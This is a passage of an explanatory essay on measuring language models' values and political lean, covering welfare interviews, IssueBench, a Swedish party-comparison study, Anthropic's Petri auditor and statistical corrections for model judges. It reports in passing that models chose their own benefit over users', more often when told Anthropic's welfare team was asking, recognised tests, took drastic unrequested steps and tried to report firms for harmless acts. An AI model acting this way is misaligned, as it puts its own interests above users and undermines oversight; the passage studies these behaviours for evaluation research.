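The interviewer's stated identity also affects the answers. In another test, models chose between a change that would improve their own situation and a minor benefit to a user, such as saving several hours. Claude Opus 4.6 chose its own benefit 47% of the time under a neutral prompt, and 80% of the time when the prompt began by saying that Anthropic's model welfare team was asking. Mythos Preview's rate also rose substantially, from 59% to either 83% or 91% (the card gives both figures). An expert who states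 her profession may therefore get different answers than an anonymous user would.

Background information also affects a model's answers. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that this later model estimated a 41% chance that it deserves moral consideration, but only 15% to 35% after receiving internal documents and the draft system card. He says that supplying this material stacked the deck, because the draft could anchor the model's estimate. The material may equally have corrected mistakes, which is why Anthropic gave such documents to Mythos Preview.

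Small samples make such effects hard to detect. In the three manual interviews, Mythos Preview's estimate of the same chance ranged from 5% to 40%. Anthropic mostly reports opinions that came up in all three. A view that the model expresses in half of all conversations has a one-in-eight chance of coming up in all three, and even one that it expresses in 80% of them has only about a one-in-two chance. The researchers also ended each interview by asking the model whether it agreed with concerns from the other two, and it is more likely to agree with a concern when asked than to raise it unprompted.

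Hours are a poor measure of sample size. Each block was one conversation, so the psychiatrist's 20 hours amount to about three to five conversations. Eleos's 259 interviews are much better for finding rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in one conversation in a hundred, there is a 93% chance that it appears at least once in 259 conversations. The chance is lower if only some of the conversations touch on the relevant topic.

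Outsiders could not easily have repeated any of this. Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected companies, and the outside experts had worked with earlier versions of it.

### Problems that interviews share with surveys

An interviewer who asks a model about its values relies on self-report, just as a questionnaire does. Rating text the model wrote for an ordinary task avoids some of the problems with self-report.

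| Problem in surveys | Open interview | Rating text from ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Training taught the model what to say about itself | Remains | Mostly disappears |
| The model recognises the test | Remains | Less likely |
| Wording changes the answer | Remains, and no two interviews use the same wording | Remains for the wording of the task |
| Earlier answers influence later ones | Worse than in separate calls | Disappears if each task has its own conversation |
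| Option order and forced choice | Disappear | Disappear |
| Published test items in the training data | Mostly disappears with new questions | Mostly disappears with new tasks |
| Self-descriptions predict behaviour poorly | Remains | The text is itself behaviour, but may not represent other tasks |

Training is probably the most serious of these problems for interviews. Eleos found that the model's statements about itself closely reflected the section on Claude's nature in its constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants it to have. When Anthropic traced the model's expressions of uncertainty back to its training data, it often found material about uncertainty over consciousness. An interviewer impressed by a thoughtful, hedged answer may be responding to text the developer wrote. Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 3* argues that Claude Opus 4.7 answered welfare questions as if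 it had been trained how to answer them.

The same objection appears in the models' own answers. In 83% of the automated interviews, Mythos Preview's answers included a warning that its self-reports might be unreliable because they came from training. Mowshowitz gives a figure of 97% for Claude Opus 5's warnings that it cannot introspect reliably. These warnings are also self-reports that training could have produced, so they are no better evidence than the statements they qualify.

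Interviews are also limited by the gap between what a model says and what it does. In Eleos's automated tests, Mythos Preview's stated task preferences were largely consistent, but among harmless tasks they only weakly predicted its choices. It said it preferred creative and complex tasks but did not choose them over concrete and simple ones. A skilled interviewer might have obtained a detailed and coherent account of this preference, but that account would not have helped predict the model's choices.

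## Can another model do the reading and rating?

The text a model writes for an ordinary task is better evidence of what users will get from it than its answers about itself, but someone has to read that text. Another model can read and rate it at almost any scale, and the surveyed model never has to give its answer as a number.

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) is a very large test of this kind. Röttger had also led the Political Compass study, in which models often took one position in multiple choice and another in free text. For *IssueBench*, the researchers extracted 3,916 writing requests, such as "write a blog about", and 212 political issues from real conversations between users and chatbots. They worded each issue in neutral, positive and negative forms, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". They then ran 636,000 of the possible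 combinations of request and issue five times on each of eight models, which produced about 25 million texts.

The judge sorts each text into one of six categories: only pro, mostly pro, neutral or ambivalent, mostly con, only con, and refusal. To choose a judge, two of the researchers labelled 500 replies by hand and disagreed on only 14. Labels such as "submission to authority" would probably produce far more disagreement, because it is easier to tell which side a text takes than which value it expresses. Both labellers had also worked on the study, so strangers might have agreed less. The team then tried 13 models with eight sets of instructions each. The best, Llama 3.1 70B, reached an average F1 score of 0.77, or 0.88 when "only" and "mostly" counted as the same. It almost never mistook a text in favour for a text against, so most of its errors were about the strength of a position.

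### Nearly 150,000 texts about Swedish politics

Bruinsma and colleagues, including Röttger, applied the method to their 107 Swedish policy proposals. They converted the judge's labels into scores, from +2 for "only pro" to −2 for "only con", and averaged these over the 77 writing tasks, leaving out refusals. On the proposal to introduce a third legal gender, for example, 11 of Grok's texts scored +2, one +1, 25 0, 17 −1 and 20 −2. Its position is therefore (22 + 1 − 17 − 40) ÷ 74, or about −0.46.

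The table shows the number of proposals on which at least half of a model's texts received the same label when the prompt did not ask for a side.

| Model | Only pro | Mostly pro | Neutral | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 0 | 31 | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 0 | 11 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 0 | 43 | 37 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 0 | 22 | 54 |
| GPT | 2 | 5 | 77 | 23 |
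| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 0 | 9 | 48 |

The researchers then compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties on the 97 proposals taken from voting guides. The guides code each party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2, and the distance between a model and a party is the average gap between their positions. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, at 1.45 to 1.52, although Grok was almost as close to the centre-right Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), presents the party comparison as the main result, with Grok as the exception. The release gives a total of nearly 150,000 texts, but the party comparison uses only the roughly 45,000 that the models wrote without being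 asked to take a side.

All of these results depend on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which labelled every text. The paper reports no accuracy figure for it on the Swedish texts because the human coding was still incomplete. The best indirect evidence comes from the 500 English replies in *IssueBench*, on which Gemini 2.5 Flash later did even better than Llama. That is encouraging for the direction of the labels, but it is weak evidence of how well the model labels Swedish texts.

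The finer labels need checking most, because the table's counts depend on the distinction between "only" and "mostly", where Llama made most of its errors. In *IssueBench*, each model had a "mostly pro" majority on 45 to 55 of the 212 issues. In the Swedish study, only GPT had any such majorities, on five proposals. The newer models may hedge less in Swedish, or Gemini 2.5 Flash may separate "only" from "mostly" differently.

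### In the middle of what?

Even if every label were correct, a model could appear centrist for reasons other than moderate politics. The voting guides never code a party as neutral. A model that wrote balanced texts on every proposal would score 0 on each, so its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's positions, between 1 and 2. It would be closest to the party with the mildest answers. All the distances in the study, from 1.45 to 1.92, are within the range that such a model could produce.

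A model could also reach the middle by supporting every proposal, because some come from the left and others from the right. The same can happen on a questionnaire with reverse-coded items. The prompts may encourage this. The paper's example of a neutral prompt asks for an argumentative essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which requests arguments in favour. No model wrote mostly negative texts on any proposal, whereas the models in *IssueBench* did so on 31 to 44 issues, though these included issues such as domestic violence. Apart from Grok, the models averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, a repeal that two right-wing parties strongly support. Bruinsma and colleagues warn that agreement with a proposal is not a measure of left or right.

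The comparisons between models are more reliable, since every model received the same wording. On requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants, Grok scored +1.22 and the other five averaged −0.03. Grok was also more conservative than the other models on both gender proposals. This meant opposing one and supporting the other, which a general habit of agreeing could not produce.

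Most other tests place models on the left.

| Test | Request | Yardstick | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Compass, July 2026 | Agree or disagree with statements | Fixed axes with a centre set by the test's makers | 15 of 16 models left-libertarian |
| The Washington Post, June 2026 | Direct political questions | Left-leaning and right-leaning arguments | Most of the six models leaned left |
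| *IssueBench* | Writing tasks in English | Opinions of US voters on 20 issues | All eight models much closer to Democrats |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Writing tasks in Swedish | Eight parties on 97 proposals | Social Democrats nearest, no significant differences |

DeepSeek V4 Pro took part in two of these tests. The Decoder reports that the model gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers to The Washington Post, while in the Swedish study it was just 0.15 points closer to the Social Democrats than to the Moderates. Both results can be correct, because giving a view in answer to a direct question is a different task from writing a text. The political centre also differs between the two countries. Support for a large welfare state is a left-wing position in the United States and an ordinary one in Sweden. The Social Democrats are a centre-left party that has moved right on crime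 and defence, so a model close to them can still lean mildly to the left.

*IssueBench* also used free writing and found a clear lean towards Democrats, so free writing doesn't by itself make models look moderate. A model with a position in the middle of Swedish politics also won't necessarily give voters neutral advice. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), a news release about a Danish analysis, reports that chatbots tended to favour certain parties when users asked whom to vote for. A newspaper that wants to know whether a chatbot is safe to consult before an election should test its voting advice directly.

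### A model that asks the questions

Like a questionnaire, a program that works through a fixed list of writing tasks can't follow up on an interesting reply. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool that also automates the follow-up. A researcher briefly describes a scenario and what to look for. One model, the auditor, plays the user, invents any documents and software tools the scenario needs, and talks to the model under test over several turns. If the conversation stalls, the auditor can rewind it and try something else. A judge model then reads the transcript, picks out the important passages and uses them to justify its scores.

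The 36 standard scales cover behaviour such as deceiving users and resisting shutdown. They don't cover authoritarianism, but researchers can write their own scales. For the launch, Anthropic ran 14 models through 111 scenarios with five different auditors and had five judges score every conversation. This produced 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each model. A transcript can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so reading them all by hand was impractical.

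Automated interviewers have some of the same faults as human ones. Early versions of the auditor often asked leading questions. In one test of whether a model would report wrongdoing on its own initiative, the auditor would ask, "Are there any authorities that should know?" After that, the test could show only whether the model would act on a suggestion. Anthropic improved the auditor's instructions by running it, reading the transcripts and correcting what had gone wrong. The number of finished transcripts doesn't reflect this manual work.

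Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) shows why people still need to read some of the conversations. It added a filter for implausible moves by the auditor and rewrote many scenarios, because models increasingly recognise tests. In Claude models, the two changes together cut the rate of recognition by a median of 47.3%. Several models also took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that this was probably because the new scenarios hid the opportunity for misbehaviour so well that some models missed it. The scores alone could have suggested instead that these models behave better when they don't suspect a test.

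Anthropic also warns against reading the scores as absolute rates. Many scenarios give a model no occasion to deceive, so its average deception score depends on how many such scenarios a researcher includes. Differences between models are more informative. Anthropic says the tool passes the most worrying transcripts to human reviewers, so the judge is partly a way to choose which transcripts people read.

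Petri can also test whether a simpler measure of values carries over to longer conversations. Anthropic's 2025 study of real conversations listed 3,302 values that Claude expresses with users. Such conversations are useful because nobody designed them as a test, but models get different users and requests, which makes it hard to compare the models fairly. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote 43,960 questions that each set two of these values against each other. Tim, a researcher who posted interim results on the forum LessWrong, used the answers to rank the values for each model and then had Petri probe 20 pairs of values in four models.

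Within each model, the value that ranked higher also tended to score higher in conversation. Differences between models in the rankings also appeared in conversation for some pairs of models but not others. Tim had chosen value pairs with large predicted differences, so the results for typical pairs would probably be weaker. The runs cost about $150. If each model had four conversations per pair, that is about 47 cents per conversation, compared with 1 to 10 cents for an answer in the Ethics Engine.

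Such labels are also hard to interpret. One question was how to recover deleted files for a criminal investigation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined, explaining that only people with proper legal authority could collect evidence that a court would accept. The reply received 2 out of 6 for "legal justice", but a reader could defend a 5 because the reply is almost entirely about lawful procedure.

### How closely do judges agree with people?

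In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) compared human and model ratings of this kind. They wanted models to give advice that suits a user's values, and used GPT-4o-mini to rate which of the 19 values in their version of Schwartz's theory a piece of advice expressed. To check these ratings, they had 51 people read ten replies each and rate from 1 to 6 how strongly each reply emphasised six values. Across the resulting 3,060 pairs of human and model ratings, the correlation was 0.48.

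Whether 0.48 is good depends on how well people agree with each other, because noise in human ratings limits the correlation, as it did in Contreras's study. If any two people's ratings correlate at r and their errors are independent, the limit is √r. With an r of 0.25, the limit would be 0.50 and GPT-4o-mini would nearly reach it. With an r of 0.6, the limit would be 0.77 and GPT-4o-mini would fall well short. Poole and Jahanbakhsh cite earlier work in which people agreed only moderately about the values in a text, so the limit is probably between these two figures.

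The correlation of 0.48 also combines an easy task with a hard one. For each reply, a model had already classified three of the six values as relevant to the situation and three as irrelevant. People gave the relevant values average ratings of about 4.0 to 4.6 and the irrelevant ones 3.2, so a judge that only separated the two groups would still correlate with human ratings. To compare two models on benevolence, the judge has to tell a benevolent reply from a slightly more benevolent one, and its correlation with human ratings on that task could be much lower than 0.48.

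In a second check, 52 people and GPT-4o rated how logical the advice was. The weighted kappa was 0.21 between GPT-4o and a person, and 0.10 between two people. Poole and Jahanbakhsh count this in GPT-4o's favour, since it agreed with people about twice as well as they agreed with one another. This standard is common for model judges but low, because a judge can beat the agreement between two careless readers and still be some way from right. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation here, the highest kappa a judge could reach with one person would be about √0.10, or 0.32.

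Judges do worse on some other tasks. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave two models the same rating instructions as people for simplified sentences, chatbot replies, product descriptions, code edits and travel plans. Agreement in ranking, measured by Kendall's tau, ranged from 0.03 for code edits to 0.33 for chatbot replies. Ignoring ties, a judge and a person would put two texts in the same order with probability (1 + tau) ÷ 2, or 51% to 67% of the time. None of the tasks involved values, but the range shows that a judge's success on one task doesn't guarantee success on another.

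### What an average can hide

Poole and Jahanbakhsh's ratings of logic also contain an error that the agreement figures don't show. Their study compared ordinary replies with replies adapted to a user's values, either by prompting alone or by prompting and extra training.

| Replies | Human rating | GPT-4o's rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not adapted | 4.10 | 3.97 | 0.13 |
| Adapted by prompt | 4.04 | 3.88 | 0.16 |
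| Adapted by prompt and training | 3.88 | 3.41 | 0.47 |

The human raters and GPT-4o ranked the three kinds of reply in the same order. But from the first row to the last, the human rating falls by 0.22 and GPT-4o's by 0.56, so GPT-4o made the loss of logic look about two and a half times as large. This error distorts comparisons because it grows as the replies become less logical. If GPT-4o were equally strict with every reply, all the rows would drop by the same amount and the differences between them would not change.

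Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that GPT-4o marked some replies down partly because of the values they expressed. Among replies adapted by prompt alone, those aimed at personal values such as achievement or pleasure scored 3.68 for logic, compared with 3.86 for those aimed at social values such as caring, although GPT-4o had been told to ignore which side a reply took. If they are right, this bias is especially a problem for surveys of values. The models under test also express social values more easily than personal ones, probably because their training is similar to the judge's, so the judge would share a preference with the models whose preferences it is supposed to measure.

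A model can also err mostly in one direction without lowering agreement much. *Survey question evaluation at scale* (2026), a working paper from the University of Essex, had a language model look for problems in 118 draft survey questions, using a checklist of 27 yes-or-no decisions. The model agreed with an expert about as well as novices did. But it found fewer problems than the novices, who found fewer than the expert. If the expert finds three problems in a question and the model finds none, they still agree on 24 of the 27 decisions, or 89%.

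The model was notably less likely than the expert to notice that a question invites socially desirable answers. The test involved reading questions, not rating replies, so it doesn't show that model judges overlook flattering self-descriptions. But if a team asked a model to vet the questionnaire for an automated survey, the model would be weakest at spotting a bias that affects models' own answers.

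Rare cases are even harder. If 20 of 1,000 policy statements endorse submission to authority, a judge that finds ten of them and wrongly flags ten others still classifies 98% of the statements correctly and arrives at the correct total of 20. As with human raters, this is good enough for comparing models that differ widely, but a team that wants to remove the submissive statements would miss half of them. A random check may not expose the problem. Refusals made up 0.9% of the Swedish texts, so a random sample of 540 would contain about five, too few to tell whether the judge recognises them reliably.

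Finally, a judge may favour models from its own family, perhaps because their text resembles its own. In the Swedish study, one Gemini model labelled texts written by another. There is less room for favouritism when labels describe a text's position rather than its quality, but the judge could still label texts in a familiar style as more balanced. Anthropic found slight evidence of such a bias among Petri's judges and averaged the scores of five judges to reduce it.

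Averaging the judges' scores reduces the advantage a model gets from a judge in its own family, but doesn't remove it. The five judges were two models from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google. If each raised its own family's score by 0.10, the average would rise by 0.04 for Claude and GPT models, by 0.02 for Gemini and not at all for Grok or Kimi. Petri 2.0 uses one judge from each of the three companies, which treats those companies equally but still leaves Grok without a judge from its own family. A slight bias is unlikely to explain large differences, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored worst for unprompted deception of users even though it was one of the judges.

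A larger panel helps even less against mistakes that all its members make. In one set of Petri scenarios, models sometimes tried to report a company for plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy, apparently because the story was written like a scandal. A panel of similar models could misread a transcript for the same reason, and their agreement would then look like confirmation. Researchers can detect such a mistake only by comparing the judges' ratings with people's ratings on texts of that kind.

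## How many human judgements does an automated survey still need?

Human ratings can correct a model judge's average score as well as show whether the judge is trustworthy. In the combined design, a program scores every reply, people judge a random subset of them, and the researcher uses that subset to adjust the automatic result. This automates most of the scoring and suits surveys that estimate an average, such as how authoritarian a model's policy statements are on a scale from 1 to 7.

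### Correcting the automatic average

The corrected estimate is

human mean on the subset − c × (automatic mean on the subset − automatic mean on all replies)

where c sets how much weight the automatic scores get. Suppose people give the subset an average of 3.2, while the judge gives the subset 2.8 and the whole collection 3.0. Going by the judge's scores, the subset is 0.2 points milder than the collection, so the human mean is probably a little too low. With c = 0.5, the corrected estimate is 3.2 − 0.5 × (2.8 − 3.0) = 3.3.

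If the judge scores every reply too low by the same amount, the estimate doesn't change, because both automatic means shift equally. Less regular errors don't bias the estimate either, because the subset is random and the difference between the two automatic means averages zero over many possible subsets. Whatever the value of c, the estimate therefore centres on the mean that the same raters would have given the whole collection.

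The automatic scores reduce the role of chance. Let σY and σF be the standard deviations of the human and automatic scores, r their correlation over individual replies, and n the number of replies that people judge. If the collection is very large, its automatic mean is practically fixed, and only the subset's average of (human score − c × automatic score) varies. Its variance is

(σY² − 2 × c × r × σY × σF + c² × σF²) ÷ n

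This is smallest when c = r × σY ÷ σF, which gives

(σY² ÷ n) × (1 − r²)

The first factor is the variance of the mean of the human judgements alone, so a team that would need m judgements without a program needs m × (1 − r²) with one. Because r is squared, even a program that ranks replies backwards can help, if c is negative.

*The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) applied this method to language models' predecessors and proved that no unbiased estimator using the same scores has a lower worst-case variance. In practice, a team has to estimate c from the subset, which adds a small bias that shrinks quickly as the subset grows. The saving is also smaller if the collection is small relative to the subset. With ten unjudged replies for every judged one, it is 10/11 of r².

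### What 400 judgements become

If human ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 400 ratings has a standard error of 0.05. The table shows how many human judgements give the same precision with the help of a judge. The savings are based on the KAIST labellers' rates of $1.30 and 257.8 seconds per judgement.

| Correlation r | Judgements needed | Money saved | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
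| 0 | 400 | $0 | 0 hours |
| 0.3 | 364 | $47 | 2.6 hours |
| 0.5 | 300 | $130 | 7.2 hours |
| 0.7 | 204 | $255 | 14 hours |
| 0.9 | 76 | $421 | 23 hours |

None of these savings would cover the $726 that the earlier estimate assumed for 40 hours of preparing a model judge. With a correlation of 0.9, the combined savings would cover that cost once two models had been surveyed, but with a correlation of 0.3 it would take sixteen. Both figures assume that the judge works equally well on every model, and ignore its small fee per reply.

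A team rarely knows r in advance and has to estimate it from a pilot. If a pilot of 50 replies gives a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.68, so the saving could be anywhere from 7% to 47%. The pilot judgements can count towards the final subset if the team picked those replies at random.

### Which correlation counts

The r in the formula is the correlation between human and automatic scores for individual replies by the model under study. Many of the correlations that researchers report for automated surveys measure something else. Contreras correlated scores across 25 models, and Song and colleagues compared the order of constructs within a model, so neither result can be used as r.

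An automated judge could correlate perfectly with human ratings across models and still save no human work. This would happen if it recognised each model by its style and gave all of that model's replies the same score, equal to the model's true average. Its scores would never vary within a model, so they couldn't show whether a subset of replies is milder than the rest. A questionnaire also gives only one score per model, so it can't reduce the number of that model's essays that people have to read.

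Correlations over individual replies can also mislead if they pool different kinds of material. In the KAIST comparison, Ye and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between GPT-4's scores and the labellers', which would reduce the human judgements needed by 54%. But the answers came from four models of very different quality, which may account for part of the correlation. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's correlation of 0.48 would give a reduction of 23%, and it is probably inflated too, because it pools relevant and irrelevant values.

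The best evidence of how far the two kinds of correlation can diverge comes from machine translation. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) studied how many human ratings an automatic metric saves when researchers compare two translation systems. They used six collections of translations that people had already rated, each with 11 to 17 systems and 25 to 35 metrics. For this purpose, r is the correlation between how much better people rate one system's translation of a text than the other's and how much better the metric rates it. They squared this correlation for each pair of systems and averaged the squares over all pairs.

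The table shows the metric that saved the most human judgements in each collection. The last column gives that metric's correlation with human ratings across systems, calculated from each system's average scores.

| Translation | Ratings saved | Needed instead of 400 | Correlation across systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 15.5% | 338 | 0.94 |
| English to Russian | 13.5% | 346 | 0.95 |
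| Chinese to English | 9.3% | 363 | 0.94 |
| English to Chinese | 18.6% | 326 | 0.99 |
| Japanese to English | 10.1% | 360 | 0.99 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 12.4% | 350 | 0.92 |

A high correlation across systems, shown in the last column, does not mean that people are no longer needed. The metric with the highest correlation, 0.996, would have reduced the number of human ratings needed by only 15%.

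Metrics are worse at comparing two systems than at estimating one system's average. Across all metrics and pairs of systems, the typical correlation with human judgements was 0.17 to 0.25 for differences and 0.27 to 0.43 for the scores themselves. Giving both systems the same texts is still better, because using different texts raised the variance of the corrected comparison by 11% to 167%, depending on the collection. A team comparing two language models' values should likewise send both the same prompts and have people judge both replies.

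Automated judges of political texts may reduce the number of human judgements needed by more than translation metrics do. In *IssueBench*, the judge almost never confused a text in favour with a text against, and correctly identifying that direction in every text would be enough to capture much of the variation. Degrees of submission to authority are probably harder to score. Nobody has published the relevant correlation (r) for either task.

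### Noise sets a ceiling

Chaganty and colleagues collected 10,000 human judgements of summaries and of answers to questions. The metrics of the time reduced the number of judgements needed by 7% to 13% at best, an even smaller reduction than with the translation metrics.

Weak metrics were part of the reason human judgements were still needed. ROUGE-L, which scores an answer by its word overlap with a reference answer, correlated at only 0.31 with human judgements of one system's answers. It gave low scores to correct answers that were worded differently from the reference. People accepted 76% of the distinct answers, but only 21% scored above 0.5 on ROUGE-L.

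Disagreement between raters also limited the saving. Even a perfect metric can't predict the random part of one person's rating, so the largest possible saving equals the reliability of a single rating. For the overall quality of summaries, half of the variance in ratings was noise, so a perfect metric could have saved at most half of the human judgements. If two people's ratings of authoritarianism correlate at 0.4, even a perfect metric can save at most 40% of them.

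Improving the human task can therefore save as many human judgements as improving the automated judge. When Chaganty and colleagues asked people to correct summaries and counted the edits, instead of asking for ratings, the ratio of noise to real variation fell from 1.00 to 0.36. That raises the largest possible saving in human judgements from 50% to 74%. However, edits cost $0.40 per summary, compared with $0.15 for ratings, and the number of edits measures quality differently from a rating.

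Two of their smaller findings could help with measuring values. Raters were noisier on a five-point scale than on a three-point one, which suggests that seven points are too many for judging an essay. Raters also did better work, at no extra cost, when they had to highlight the passage that supported their verdict on an answer. A rater could similarly mark the sentence that endorses submission. This may not work for every construct, because raters of summaries could not reliably locate the language errors they complained about.

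### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) generalises the same idea to cover quantiles and regression coefficients as well as averages. A team could use it to estimate, for example, how much more authoritarian a model's replies become when the prompt mentions an emergency. Its confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about the model that supplies the automatic scores.

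Valid intervals can still be wide. For an average, the original method amounts to fixing c at 1, which gives a weak judge too much weight. If human and automatic scores have the same spread, the variance is 2 × (1 − r) times that of the human mean. At r = 0.9 this hardly matters, since the team needs 80 judgements instead of 76. At r = 0.3 it needs 560, which is 160 more than it would need without the judge. *PPI++* (2023) removes this problem by adapting the weight to the quality of the automatic scores.

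Very small subsets remain risky, because the program must estimate both the weight and the margin of error from the same few judgements. Gao and colleagues simulated comparisons between two equally good systems using 20 human-rated pairs. A standard test designed to have a 5% error rate wrongly found a difference in up to 12.3% of cases. The error rate stayed close to 5% with a test that repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random to see how large a gap chance can produce.

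Leaving out the human ratings is much worse. For GEMBA, a metric that uses a language model to score translations, 95% intervals based only on automatic scores contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. They were also very narrow, so they looked precise. After the correction, the intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human ratings alone.

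### Errors that remain

The correction moves the automatic average towards the raters' average. If the raters share a halo effect, the corrected score contains it too, and collecting more judgements only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

A correction measured on one model may be wrong for another. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's ratings of logic, GPT-4o was only slightly stricter than people with ordinary replies, but much stricter with those of a specially trained model. Correcting the trained model's score by the gap measured on ordinary replies would have left it 0.34 points too low. Chaganty and colleagues found that the correlation between metrics and human judgements varied considerably from system to system. Each new model therefore needs fresh human judgements, both to correct the average score and to find out how many such judgements the automated judge saves.

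A team needs enough human-coded replies for each average it wants to report separately. The Swedish election study set aside 540 replies for human coding. If divided evenly among the six models, that gives 90 per model, enough for a rough correction of each model's overall average. But six models and 107 proposals make 642 combinations, so there is less than one coded reply for each. To correct the estimate of Grok's position on a third legal gender, the researchers would have to assume that the judge makes the same errors on that topic as on all the others.

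The correction also doesn't reveal behaviour that the scoring instructions leave out. If people and the judge both score submission to authority, a model could flatter every user who mentions a government job without changing the result. Readers might notice this anyway and write it down, but they have fewer chances to do so in the combined design because they read fewer replies. A habit that appears in one reply in a hundred has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in 400 replies, but only a 53% chance in 76.

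### Letting the program choose what people read

A team looking for rare replies can instead use the program to pick out cases for people to read. Anthropic's Petri, for example, passes the most worrying transcripts to human reviewers. The program's score then isn't part of the result, so a false alarm takes a reviewer only a few minutes to read.

In the earlier example of 1,000 policy statements, 20 are submissive and the judge flags 20, ten of them correctly. Someone who reads only the flagged statements finds ten submissive ones in under an hour and a half. Someone who reads statements at random would have to read about 500 to find ten, which would take 36 hours.

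But researchers can learn almost nothing about how common submission is from the flagged statements alone. Half of them are submissive, compared with 2% of the collection, and they don't include the ten submissive statements that the judge missed. To estimate the total, someone also has to read a random sample of the unflagged statements. If two of 200 are submissive, the estimate for all 980 unflagged statements is 9.8. Adding the ten submissive statements that the judge flagged gives a total of about 20.

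The table compares four ways to use human readers on this collection. The typical error is the standard error of the estimated total.

| What people read | Judgements | Submissive statements found, on average | Typical error of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged statements only | 20 | 10 | No estimate possible |
| Random statements | 220 | 4.4 | 8.3 |
| Random statements, with the automatic correction | 220 | 4.4 | 7.3 |
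| All flagged and 200 random unflagged statements | 220 | 12 | 6.2 |

Here the mixed design finds the most cases and gives the best estimate. It has this advantage because submission is rare, and the advantage would be smaller for a trait that appears in half of the replies. The advantage also depends on the judge's instructions, since a program that screens for submission will not flag a statement that calls for violence against protesters. Researchers can catch what the screen misses only through the random part of their reading, so a team that drops that part to save time can no longer tell how much was missed.
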